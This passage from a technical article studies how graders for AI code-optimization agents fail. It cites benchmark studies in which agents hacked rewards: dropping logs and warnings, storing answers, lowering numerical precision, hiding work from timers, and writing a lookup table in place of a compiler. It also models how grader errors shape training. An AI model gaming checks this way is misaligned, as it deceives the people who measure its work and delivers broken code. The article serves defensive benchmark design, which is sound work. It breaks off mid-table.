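The evidence is also mostly limited to false alarms about values, types, messages and responses, so it gives little indication of how often a correct optimization changes a log line, a warning or the order of external calls.

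A maintainer could measure how often strict checks reject correct work by comparing each program's recorded behaviour before and after an expert optimization patch. None of these studies uses such patches, but SWE-fficiency has 498 and GSO has them for 102 tasks. Observables that often change are poor candidates for exact comparison, because the grader would reject the benchmark's own reference solutions. For example, if 50 of the 498 SWE-fficiency patches changed the log, a grader that compared logs exactly would reject a tenth of them. If none did, the true rate of log changes for patches of this kind would probably be below 0.6%.

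Such a count would be too low for behaviour the projects' tests already check, because Ma and colleagues excluded every pull request that modified a test. It should be more informative about logs and warnings, which those tests seldom cover. A few of the changes might have done damage that the experts didn't notice, so someone would have to read them before treating them all as harmless.

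## How agents exploit behaviours that are not compared

Expert patches can show which behaviours a careful developer changes to gain speed. An agent rewarded for speed has a reason to change more than the developer would, because dropping any time-consuming behaviour that the grader doesn't compare makes the program faster.

### A theorem about incomplete rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a general version of this problem. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can only give an agent a reward that covers $J$ of them, with $J < L$. If $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$, the model assumes the following:

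- The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level $b_i$.
- The reward rises with every attribute it covers, and the agent keeps going until the reward is as high as the limits allow.

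Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state $s^*$, every attribute $k$ that the reward leaves out is at its minimum:

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

An attribute that the reward omits must end at its minimum. If it ended any higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward covers, and get more reward, so the state wouldn't be final.

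This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. The theorem assumes that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set for every $u$.) Optimizing any incomplete reward then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the paper's example, a recommendation system is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement quality but not for content diversity or community well-being, and total utility rises at first and then falls.

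In a grader that rewards speed and checks only outputs, the shared resource is running time, and the output check further limits which states are possible. Suppose a version of the price function takes 100 ms: 60 ms to build the table, 38 ms to write the log and 2 ms to print warnings. An agent that can't build the table any faster can still reach a speedup of 100/60 ≈ 1.67 by deleting the log and the warnings.

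Deleting only the warnings gives a speedup of 1.02, which timing noise could easily hide. The theorem assumes an agent that pursues every gain, however small, but a real agent has little reason to pursue one that the grader can't measure. Behaviours that take a lot of time, such as logging or forcing data to disk, are therefore more at risk of being deleted than those that take little.

Most programs also contain waste. For example, removing the price function's repeated exchange-rate requests makes it faster without making anything else worse. In the model, the program starts well inside its limits, so an agent can first make improvements that sacrifice nothing, then start to sacrifice other behaviours when those improvements run out.

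An experiment in an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with that order. Three language models tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on a graphics processor, in 43 tasks. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers also measured how fast a whole neural network trained with the new kernel in place. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of that gap probably doesn't reflect exploitation, because speeding up a kernel that accounts for little of the training time barely speeds up training.

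Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result that supports binding observables. If the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the reward equals the person's utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. A binding observable imposes this restriction on one behaviour.

The guarantee requires the restriction to cover everything the person cares about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The restriction also rules out trades the person would welcome, such as a shorter log in exchange for a faster program. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some further assumptions, the person can reach the best possible state by revising at regular intervals which attributes the agent may change.

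A comparator that allows some change, such as through a memory budget or a numerical tolerance, replaces the lowest possible level $b_k$ with a floor the maintainer chooses. The first theorem then predicts that a capable agent will use the whole allowance if doing so saves time. The maintainer should therefore choose a level that would be acceptable in every rewrite.

### Hack rates in GSO

Shetty and Jain (2025), two of the creators of the GSO benchmark, built a detector after seeing agents cheat in more and more patches. For each patch, they give GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric for distinguishing real improvement from gaming the benchmark. They run GPT-5 several times independently, get a verdict with reasons each time, and take the majority verdict. If four out of five verdicts are that a patch is a hack, it gets that label with a confidence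 of 0.8.

On average, the detector labelled 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. The correctness tests caught only about 40% of these hacks, and those that passed made up 18% of all attempts. That share was as high as 30% for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. The agents interfered with the test environment, stored the results of calls, fitted their code to the test inputs and deleted features. Shetty and Jain don't publish a count for each kind of hack.

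The detector was tuned by checking hundreds of patches it had flagged as hacks. These checks can reveal honest patches that it wrongly flagged, although no error rate is given. They can't reveal how many hacks it missed, because they covered only flagged patches. Agreement between repeated readings by the same model is also weak evidence that a verdict is right, since the model may make the same mistake every time.

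These figures describe models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents cheat. They do show that a grader using real repositories and tests can accept many hacks.

GSO's 95% speed threshold removes many hacks. Shetty and Jain found that the hack rate fell as they raised the threshold, because crude tricks seldom make the code that fast. SWE-fficiency has no such threshold, so a crude hack can still raise a model's score there. The GSO leaderboard also has a "Hack-Adjusted" column, which lowers a model's score for detected hacks.

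### Exploits and their remedies

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) count exploits by kind in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 GPU kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. They ran an AI optimizer on every problem and rejected 589 of its submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking, using automatic checks during the run and a language model that read the code.

The table sorts exploits by what would stop them. The last column gives the number of rejected submissions in the four largest categories that Lin and colleagues report.

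| Exploit | What would stop it | Rejected submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a feature or side effect | a wider observation set | no such category |
| Storing answers and returning them later | new or changed inputs | 67 |
| Calculating with lower numerical precision | a tighter comparator | 259 |
| Tampering with the timer, or hiding work from it | isolation of the measuring code | 234 (134 and 100) |

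If each submission counts once, the other 29 belong to rarer kinds, such as moving work to background threads or skipping the calculation after the first correctness check passes.

None of these categories requires comparing more kinds of behaviour, partly because a GPU kernel returns numbers and has few side effects to drop. Code in an ordinary repository also writes logs, raises exceptions and changes files, so dropped behaviour probably accounts for a larger share of exploits there. Estimating how much larger would require a breakdown of GSO's hacks.

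### Dropped features and effects

Zhao and colleagues mention two exploits in kernel optimization that leave the compared output unchanged. One is to disable gradients, which show how a network's output would change if each of its parameters changed. Training needs gradients, but a test that only runs the network forward doesn't, so the agent can save time by no longer supporting them. A grader would catch this by comparing the gradients as well.

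An agent can also change a precision setting that applies to the whole process. Other code that runs later in the same process becomes less accurate, although its developers changed nothing. A grader would catch this by comparing the process's settings before and after the call.

In both cases the grader can keep the same inputs and only has to record something else about the run. The same is true when a rewrite drops a warning about a file the grader already uses. Detecting other deletions requires a new input. For example, if an agent removes support for an optional argument, the return value changes only when a test uses that argument.

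### Stored answers

SpecBench contains an extreme case of stored answers. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a program, such as a database or an operating system kernel, from a written specification. The agent can run visible tests, most of which exercise one feature at a time. Held-out tests then exercise the same features in combination.

In one task, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a C compiler but produced a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. The "compiler" looked up each program in the table and emitted code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible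 tests.

A grader can catch a lookup table used in place of a compiler by testing it on a single program that isn't in the table. Recording more about each run would be an awkward way to catch it, because the table gives the right output on every visible test. The obvious difference from a real compiler is in how the table works, which a speed grader should leave free to change.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, limits the benefit of memorising answers by testing each kernel on 20 public cases and 80 hidden ones. An agent that only stored the public answers would pass at most a fifth of the 100 cases.

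Showing the agent more tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

They use the term "reward hacking" for the whole gap between the two scores, but deliberate exploits such as the table were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its features didn't share information about the tables. An agent that speeds up a working program starts with features that already work together, so this problem should be less common in code-improvement tasks.

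A grader that seems to be missing an observable can instead be missing inputs. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passes a suite of more than 900 programs used to test the GCC compiler. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that GCC rejects. To catch this, the grader would have needed invalid programs as inputs. Comparing error messages and exit codes on the GCC suite wouldn't have revealed it, because that suite only checks that valid programs run correctly.

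The new inputs also have to produce noticeably different outputs. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to write faster GPU kernels. Some of its kernels stored a result under the input's memory address and returned it whenever a later input had the same address. The later input held different numbers, but in a few cases the old result was still within the comparator's tolerance. For example, the averages of two sets of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by less than 0.001 more than 98% of the time. A kernel that calculates such an average could return an old result and usually pass with a tolerance of 0.001.

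Treating some inputs specially can be legitimate. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, had AI agents write a kernel that picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens (units of text) from each sequence. If a sequence has no more than 2,048 tokens, the kernel skips the scoring, since every token qualifies. On the 69 of 128 test workloads where every sequence was that short, the kernel ran between 477 and 5,366 times as fast as the reference program. The shortcut would also pass hidden tests, because it gives the right answer for any sequence that short, including ones the agents never saw.

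### Lowered precision

Lowered precision was the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench, accounting for 44% of the rejected submissions. A problem might call for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. The agent instead calculates with 16-bit numbers, which can be much faster but hold only about three digits, and converts the result back to 32 bits. The output then has the right type, and its errors are small enough to pass.

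A price of 19.99 in the price file becomes 19.984375 when stored as a 16-bit floating-point number. A comparator with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept the change, although the price now rounds to 19.98. Over 10,000 sales at that price, the total would be 56.25 too low.

An observation set that includes the returned prices already covers this behaviour, so adding logs or system calls to it would not help. Lin and colleagues tightened the tolerances instead. For most problems, they compared the reference program with itself over repeated runs on random inputs, measured how much tolerance it needed, and multiplied the absolute part by 1.25.

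Lower precision can also be a legitimate optimization. Lin and colleagues permit it on problems that don't need all 32 bits, as long as the input and output types match and the results stay within tight tolerances. A clear rule like this matters because an agent that uses all of a tolerance has done nothing wrong if the tolerance describes the error that users will accept, but is exploiting a limit that is too loose if the maintainer only meant it to absorb harmless rounding.

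Requiring an exact match can rule out faster methods whose results would have been good enough. The contest for which Luo and colleagues built their token-selection kernel required the selected tokens to match the reference exactly, so the agents calculated the scores with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and didn't use the GPU's tensor cores, which are specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. An exact comparator may still be right for that task.

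### Tampered measurement

Some exploits interfere with the grader's measurements without changing the program's behaviour. In the initial version of CUDA-L1, 82 of the 250 kernels sent work to a separate GPU queue that the timer didn't track. The average speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the calculations took as long as before.

Other kernels returned an object that looked like a result but whose values had not yet been calculated. The calculation ran only when the correctness check read the object, after the timer had stopped. A third group reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing fewer items at a time than the task specified. Gao and colleagues describe kernels in another benchmark that did nothing and passed because their output memory still held the reference program's answer.

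Comparing more of the program's behaviour would at best address the problem indirectly, because the fault is in the grader. Li and colleagues changed their grader to wait for every queue before stopping the timer and to check that the result was an ordinary, fully calculated object. They also found that prompt instructions alone did not stop the agent from hiding work from the timer.

A grader for ordinary repositories can apply the same principle by running the agent's code in one process and the timer in another that the code can't modify. The grader should also control the workload, clear old results from memory and read the complete output before it stops the timer.

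Lin and colleagues also check whether the addresses of important timing functions changed during the run. This adds an observable, but it describes the state of the measuring code, and the check would be unnecessary if the agent's code couldn't reach the measuring code.

Isolation can also cause false alarms. To prevent hidden work, Lin and colleagues ban programs from using multiple GPU queues, although honest programs use them to run work in parallel. They consider the ban acceptable because the large kernels in their benchmark gain little from extra queues. Gao and colleagues restrict such programs too, because their tools can't yet follow every queue reliably.

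### When caching is a real improvement

Caching is harder to judge because it can be a hack in a benchmark and a good optimization in production. A web server that receives the same request thousands of times should store the answer. A benchmark that repeats one request 50 times rewards an agent just as much for storing the answer, even if real requests almost never repeat.

First, the stored answer must stay correct, which the grader can test the same way it would catch Rewrite C.

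A correct cache can still produce a misleading speedup. Let $h$ be the share of requests that the program can answer from the cache, $T_{\text{cold}}$ the time when the answer isn't stored, and $T_{\text{warm}}$ the time when it is. The average time per request is

$$T = (1 - h)\,T_{\text{cold}} + h\,T_{\text{warm}}$$

Suppose the original price function takes 10 seconds. A rewrite with a correct cache takes 10.1 seconds for a new file, because it also stores the table, and 0.01 seconds for a file that hasn't changed since the last request.

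| Use | Requests answered from the cache | Average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing loop with 50 requests for one file | 98% | 0.21 s | 47 |
| Half of the requests are repeats | 50% | 5.06 s | 2.0 |
| One request in ten is a repeat | 10% | 9.09 s | 1.1 |
| Every file is new | 0% | 10.1 s | 0.99 |

The code and its outputs are the same in every row, so comparing behaviour cannot determine which speedup is right. The right speedup depends on how often the shop requests the same unchanged file.

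Luo and colleagues met this problem when their benchmark reused input memory across timing runs. An agent stored the output of the first run and returned it on later runs, and the reported speedup on one task sometimes exceeded 1,000 times. The size alone didn't prove the figure false, because the token-selection kernel, which had no such cache, averaged a reported speedup of about 1,101 times over its reference program.

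They responded by adding rules to every agent's initial prompt. The rules forbid caches that recognize a particular input object, reuse of stored data between timing runs, and other shortcuts that work only for the test samples. If a speedup depends on a cache that would also work in real use, the agent must report the cold and warm times separately.

Contest organizers later measured the final kernel for the affected task and found it 1.71 times as fast as an established library. The ratio calculated from the researchers' figures, measured on their own machine, is 1.97. The independent result is good evidence that most of the final gain was real, but it doesn't show how much the prompt rules contributed. Li and colleagues' experience suggests that a grader shouldn't depend on such rules alone.

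A code-improvement grader can measure both times itself. It gets the cold time by sending a previously unused input to a fresh process, and the warm time by repeating that request. For the price function, it would report 10.1 seconds and 0.01 seconds instead of a single 47-fold speedup. The maintainer can then use these times and the repeat rate in the shop's request logs to calculate the average time.

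A benchmark built from public repositories usually has no such logs. The safest choice is then to reward only the cold time, much as Deng and colleagues did in timing only the first run. This gives no credit for a cache that would help real users, so the benchmark should make an exception for workloads where repeated requests are part of the task. Rewrite A's reuse of exchange rates doesn't need this exception, because it saves time even on a first run.

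## What grader errors do to an agent in training

When researchers use a grader only to rank models, a wrong verdict changes one score. In training, a wrong verdict also changes how the agent later rewrites code, so the same error can become more common.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at one task, the grader gives each a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts the reward $r_i$ of each attempt in the group into an *advantage*:

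$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d + \epsilon}$$

$m$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $d$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a grader accepts two of eight attempts, giving them a reward of 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

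### Random errors

Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the grader accepts a bad attempt (a missed breakage) and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a good one (a false alarm). Suppose for now that these errors are random, so every bad attempt has the same chance of acceptance whatever it contains, and every good attempt has the same chance of rejection. A good attempt then has an expected reward of $1 - \rho^-$ and a bad one $\rho^+$. The difference is

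$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a share $q$ of the attempts are good, the average expected reward is

$$q(1 - \rho^-) + (1 - q)\rho^+ = \rho^+ + Jq$$

Subtracting this average from each expected reward gives

$$\text{good: } (1 - \rho^-) - (\rho^+ + Jq) = J(1 - q), \qquad \text{bad: } \rho^+ - (\rho^+ + Jq) = -Jq$$

A perfect grader has $J = 1$ and gives $1 - q$ and $-q$, so random errors multiply the learning signal by $J$. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, that this is exact only before dividing by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.

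Take two invented graders, a loose one with a small observation set and a strict one with a large set:

| | Loose grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work accepted, $\rho^+$ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Good work rejected, $\rho^-$ | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| $J$ | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gap between good and bad after dividing by the standard deviation, if half the attempts are good | 1.59 | 1.43 |

The loose grader looks better on both measures, although it accepts four times as much bad work. It won't always do better, even with random errors, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare rewards. In very large groups, the strict grader gives the larger gap when fewer than about a third of attempts are good.

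*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how $J$ affects a whole training run. If $J$ is positive, the share of bad attempts falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if $J$ is negative, bad attempts come to dominate. A positive $J$ below 1 mainly slows training, which at $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free grader. By the same rule, if a grader rejects 39% of good work because of accidental differences and makes no other errors, $J$ is 0.61 and training would need about 1.6 times as many steps.

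They tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| $J$ | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
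| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted direction at every value of $J$. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Many training set-ups also penalise the model for moving away from its starting version. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, random errors under such a penalty lower the model's final performance as well as its learning speed.

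The two rows with $J = 0.3$ suggest that accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work. This fits the effect of the standard deviation, since good attempts were rare at the start. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with a clean grader, 47.8 when the grader rejected 10% of good answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of bad ones.

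It also matters whether an error affects one attempt or a whole group of attempts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. In their main experiment, they reversed all of a group's test results with probability $p$. This changes the expected advantages from $A$ to $(1 - 2p)A$, which keeps the ranking of the attempts as long as $p$ is below one half.

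When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for whole groups of attempts, the trained model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at every tested rate up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the data are consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points. When they reversed the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. They ran the individual version only twice, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

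This suggests that, for a code-improvement grader, an accident that affects every attempt does less harm than one that affects a few. If the stand-in for the currency service is down and the grader rejects all eight rewrites, the model learns nothing from that group. If a stray timestamp makes the grader reject one good rewrite out of eight, training makes the model less likely to produce that rewrite.

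Some models tolerate less noise than this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

### Errors that an agent can learn

A *systematic* error depends on a feature of the attempt, such as its format or a particular word. The agent can learn to include features that make the grader accept bad work, or to avoid those that make it reject good work. The error rates then change during training, so a $J$ measured at the start can soon be out of date.

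Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted one error at a time in an otherwise perfect checker and trained two models with it. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model then solved on the first try:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
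| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A grader that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers did far less harm than one that accepted every answer containing a particular trigger word. The two trigger words, "Certainly" and "python", had very different effects because the models learned the behaviour that usually goes with each word. "Certainly" tends to open an ordinary worked solution, so the models kept reasoning mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote Python-like code they could not run and made up its output.

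Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. If a trigger is already common and $C(t)$ is negative, rewarding it reinforces worse-than-average work and training tends to collapse. If $C(t)$ is positive, the model usually stops improving at a mediocre level. A rare trigger with a negative $C(t)$ tends to disappear before the model learns to use it.

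In the earlier example, suppose the agent learns a pattern that gets nearly every bad attempt past the loose grader. Then $\rho^+$ rises from 0.20 towards 1, and $J$ falls from 0.78 towards about −0.02. If the agent instead learns to avoid the strict grader's false alarms, $\rho^-$ falls to zero and $J$ rises from 0.70 to 0.95. These figures are rough because the formula assumes random errors. The 0.95 figure also assumes that the agent can't learn to exploit the 5% of bad work that the strict grader accepts.

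Making a checker stricter doesn't always help. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by allowing errors in only one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended with worse results, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten largely prevented the mediocre plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two. The models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. When the faulty checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the word, and training was almost as good as with a clean checker. A grader might therefore get much of the benefit of a resource-intensive comparison by running it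 on a random half of attempts, though nobody in these studies tried this with program behaviour.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They take the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues. Other studies found learned errors that nobody had planted. In one, a language model grader tended to approve answers with certain stock openings. After the agent was trained against this grader, 94% of its outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:".

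The survey also reports that an agent can pick up an exploit before reinforcement learning starts. Researchers trained six models on recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Pipelines that turn performance work into recorded agent sessions could have the same effect if a few sessions drop a log line or a warning.

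Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, shows that an optimizer can exploit a faulty checker while seeing only its rewards. One of the checkers, for code, accepted printed text as proof of a correct result. On arithmetic tasks, a simple search reached an average reward of 0.97, although a stricter checker accepted just 15% of its answers. The search chose from prepared templates that already included exploits, and Ray didn't train a language model, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a real agent would discover an exploit by itself.

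### Tests with permanent gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that training on ordinary test suites did much less damage than we would expect if agents readily learned every error they met. Those suites accept the same wrong programs every time, so such learning should do visible damage. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and the margin for a harmful effect before collecting the data, so the result is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of analysis.

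Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 MBPP problems. One group earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, including the starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), the five random seeds and the 400 training steps.

The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training than the larger test set did, but models trained with the larger set were only 0.20 points better on new problems. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Results for two other model families were also below the margin.

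The original tests rewarded real mistakes. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and judged about 48% of them to be wrong. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the additional tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. The models seem to have kept their old errors without learning to exploit the tests.

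The one hint of harm came from 47 new problems whose original tests had known gaps, where the models trained on the larger set did 1.6 points better. Zhang found this after looking at the data, and it didn't replicate cleanly in the other model families.

This is evidence against the strongest warnings about incomplete tests, at least for small models, short programs and 400 steps. The group comparison helps to explain the result. Wrong programs that pass get the same reward of 1 as right ones, so training does not favour the wrong ones when a group contains both. The trouble arises when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

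### What this implies for warnings and logs

None of these experiments trained an agent to speed up existing code under different observation sets. Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders for agents that work on long tasks, but no studies of how those graders' errors affect agents in training. Egashira and colleagues list code generation among the areas still to test. Conclusions about particular observables are therefore inferences from results on arithmetic problems and short programs.

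Unlike the gaps in Zhang's tests, an unchecked warning lets an agent earn more than honest work does, because dropping it saves a little time. Suppose eight rewrites of the price function all pass. Six keep the warnings and run 1.50 times as fast as the original, and two drop them and run 1.53 times as fast. With the speedup as the reward, the advantages are:

| | Keep the warnings | Drop the warnings |
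|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Reward minus the group's mean | −0.0075 | +0.0225 |
| Advantage after dividing by the standard deviation | −0.58 | +1.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages the same as if the grader had rejected the six harmless rewrites, so even a 2% gain pushes the agent to drop the warnings just as strongly. In practice, timing noise would often hide a gain that small. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division, which would keep the training signal as small as the gain.

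The experiments on trigger words suggest that it matters how often the untrained agent already drops the warnings and whether the rewrites that drop them tend to be otherwise good. If those rewrites are usually careful optimizations that happen to lose a warning, training could make the agent better at speeding up code while also teaching it to drop warnings. Training would reinforce worse damage if the rewrites usually skip all the checks on malformed rows.

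A maintainer can estimate both quantities before training by sampling rewrites from the agent and recording their warnings. Zhang similarly sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model. The problems where those samples exploited gaps in the tests were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Sampling can still miss exploits that the agent discovers only later.

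A strict comparison of log lines has the opposite effect, because the agent can learn to avoid the false alarms. In the closest test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker designed to reject every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and, after a delay, improved at the sums almost as usual. By analogy, an agent whose rewrites fail whenever they change a log would learn to leave logging code alone.

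Qwen lost little by switching languages, since a sum is just as easy to state in Chinese. How much speedup an agent loses by avoiding logging code depends on the program. An agent could keep the cached exchange rates of Rewrite A, write all 10,000 log lines as before, and lose only the time that logging takes. But if a log line inside a loop prevents the agent from replacing the whole loop, it may lose most of the speedup. If every faster rewrite changes the log, the grader rejects them all and the agent learns nothing from that task.

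OLMo got around the ban on English differently, by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector. An agent could do the equivalent with logs by printing the expected lines without doing what they describe. Strict log comparison could encourage such false logs, although no experiment has tested this.

False alarms could also make an agent too cautious, depending on the penalty for rejection. Suppose a rejected rewrite earns 0, an unchanged program earns 1 and an accepted rewrite earns its speedup. If the grader wrongly rejects a quarter of the good rewrites, a rewrite with speedup $s$ has an expected reward of $0.75s$. This is above 1 only if $s$ is above 1.33, so the agent would learn to ignore smaller improvements. SWE-fficiency's scoring would avoid this problem because it gives a rejected patch the same score as an unchanged program.

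*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a system that compensates for false alarms. It estimates their rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker. Gupta and Joshi report that training scored 31.2 with the resulting correction and 20.4 without it when the first checker wrongly rejected certain formats. A code-improvement grader could similarly send a sample of its log rejections to a slower review. The correction can't do much about the unchecked warning, because the second checker receives only work that the first one rejected.

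## Deciding which observables bind

The grader's maintainer has to check separately for breakage the grader misses, ideally before training starts, using two sets of rewrites whose correct verdicts are already known.

One collection contains acceptable optimizations. Expert patches are the easiest to get, but the maintainer should add some of the agent's own rewrites that a person has read and approved, because an agent may speed up code in ways that experts don't. The other collection contains changes that the maintainer makes to break the code on purpose, such as deleting a warning, an input check or a call to `fsync`, or adding a cache that never expires.

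The acceptable rewrites need to be varied. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent attack a grader and another tighten it after each successful attack. They kept a tightened version only if it still accepted honest work. On KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, they saved time by checking each version against a single reference solution. The tightened grader then blocked a legitimate way of compiling GPU code that the reference solution didn't use.

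With both collections ready, the maintainer can choose observables in five steps:

1. Compare the original with itself and deal with anything that varies between runs.
2. Run every rewrite and record all candidate observables, including those that may never bind.
3. For each candidate and comparator, count the breakages that it catches and the current observation set misses. Count the acceptable rewrites that it would newly reject in the same way.
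4. Add the candidate with the largest net benefit, then recount for the others, since two observables often catch the same breakages.
5. Stop when no candidate is worth adding, and test the final set on rewrites kept out of the earlier steps.

The recordings from the second step let the maintainer try new comparators without running the programs again.

### The break-even rule

Let $p$ be the share of harmful rewrites among those the agent submits. Suppose a new binding observable raises the share of harmful rewrites that the grader rejects by $\Delta_{\text{catch}}$, and the share of acceptable rewrites that it rejects by $\Delta_{\text{alarm}}$. Over $N$ rewrites, it prevents $pN\Delta_{\text{catch}}$ missed breakages and causes $(1-p)N\Delta_{\text{alarm}}$ false alarms. If $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ are the costs of one error of each kind, the observable should bind when

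$$p\,\Delta_{\text{catch}}\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{alarm}}\,C_{\text{alarm}}$$

which is the same as

$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\Delta_{\text{alarm}}}{\Delta_{\text{catch}}}$$

The right-hand side is a break-even threshold. Judging whether a missed breakage does more harm than, say, ten false alarms is often easier than estimating the harm of either one.

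The following example uses invented numbers. A maintainer is considering two comparators for warnings on stderr, and neither is in the observation set yet.

| Comparator | Extra harmful rewrites caught | Extra acceptable rewrites rejected | Threshold at $p = 0.15$ | Threshold at $p = 0.40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
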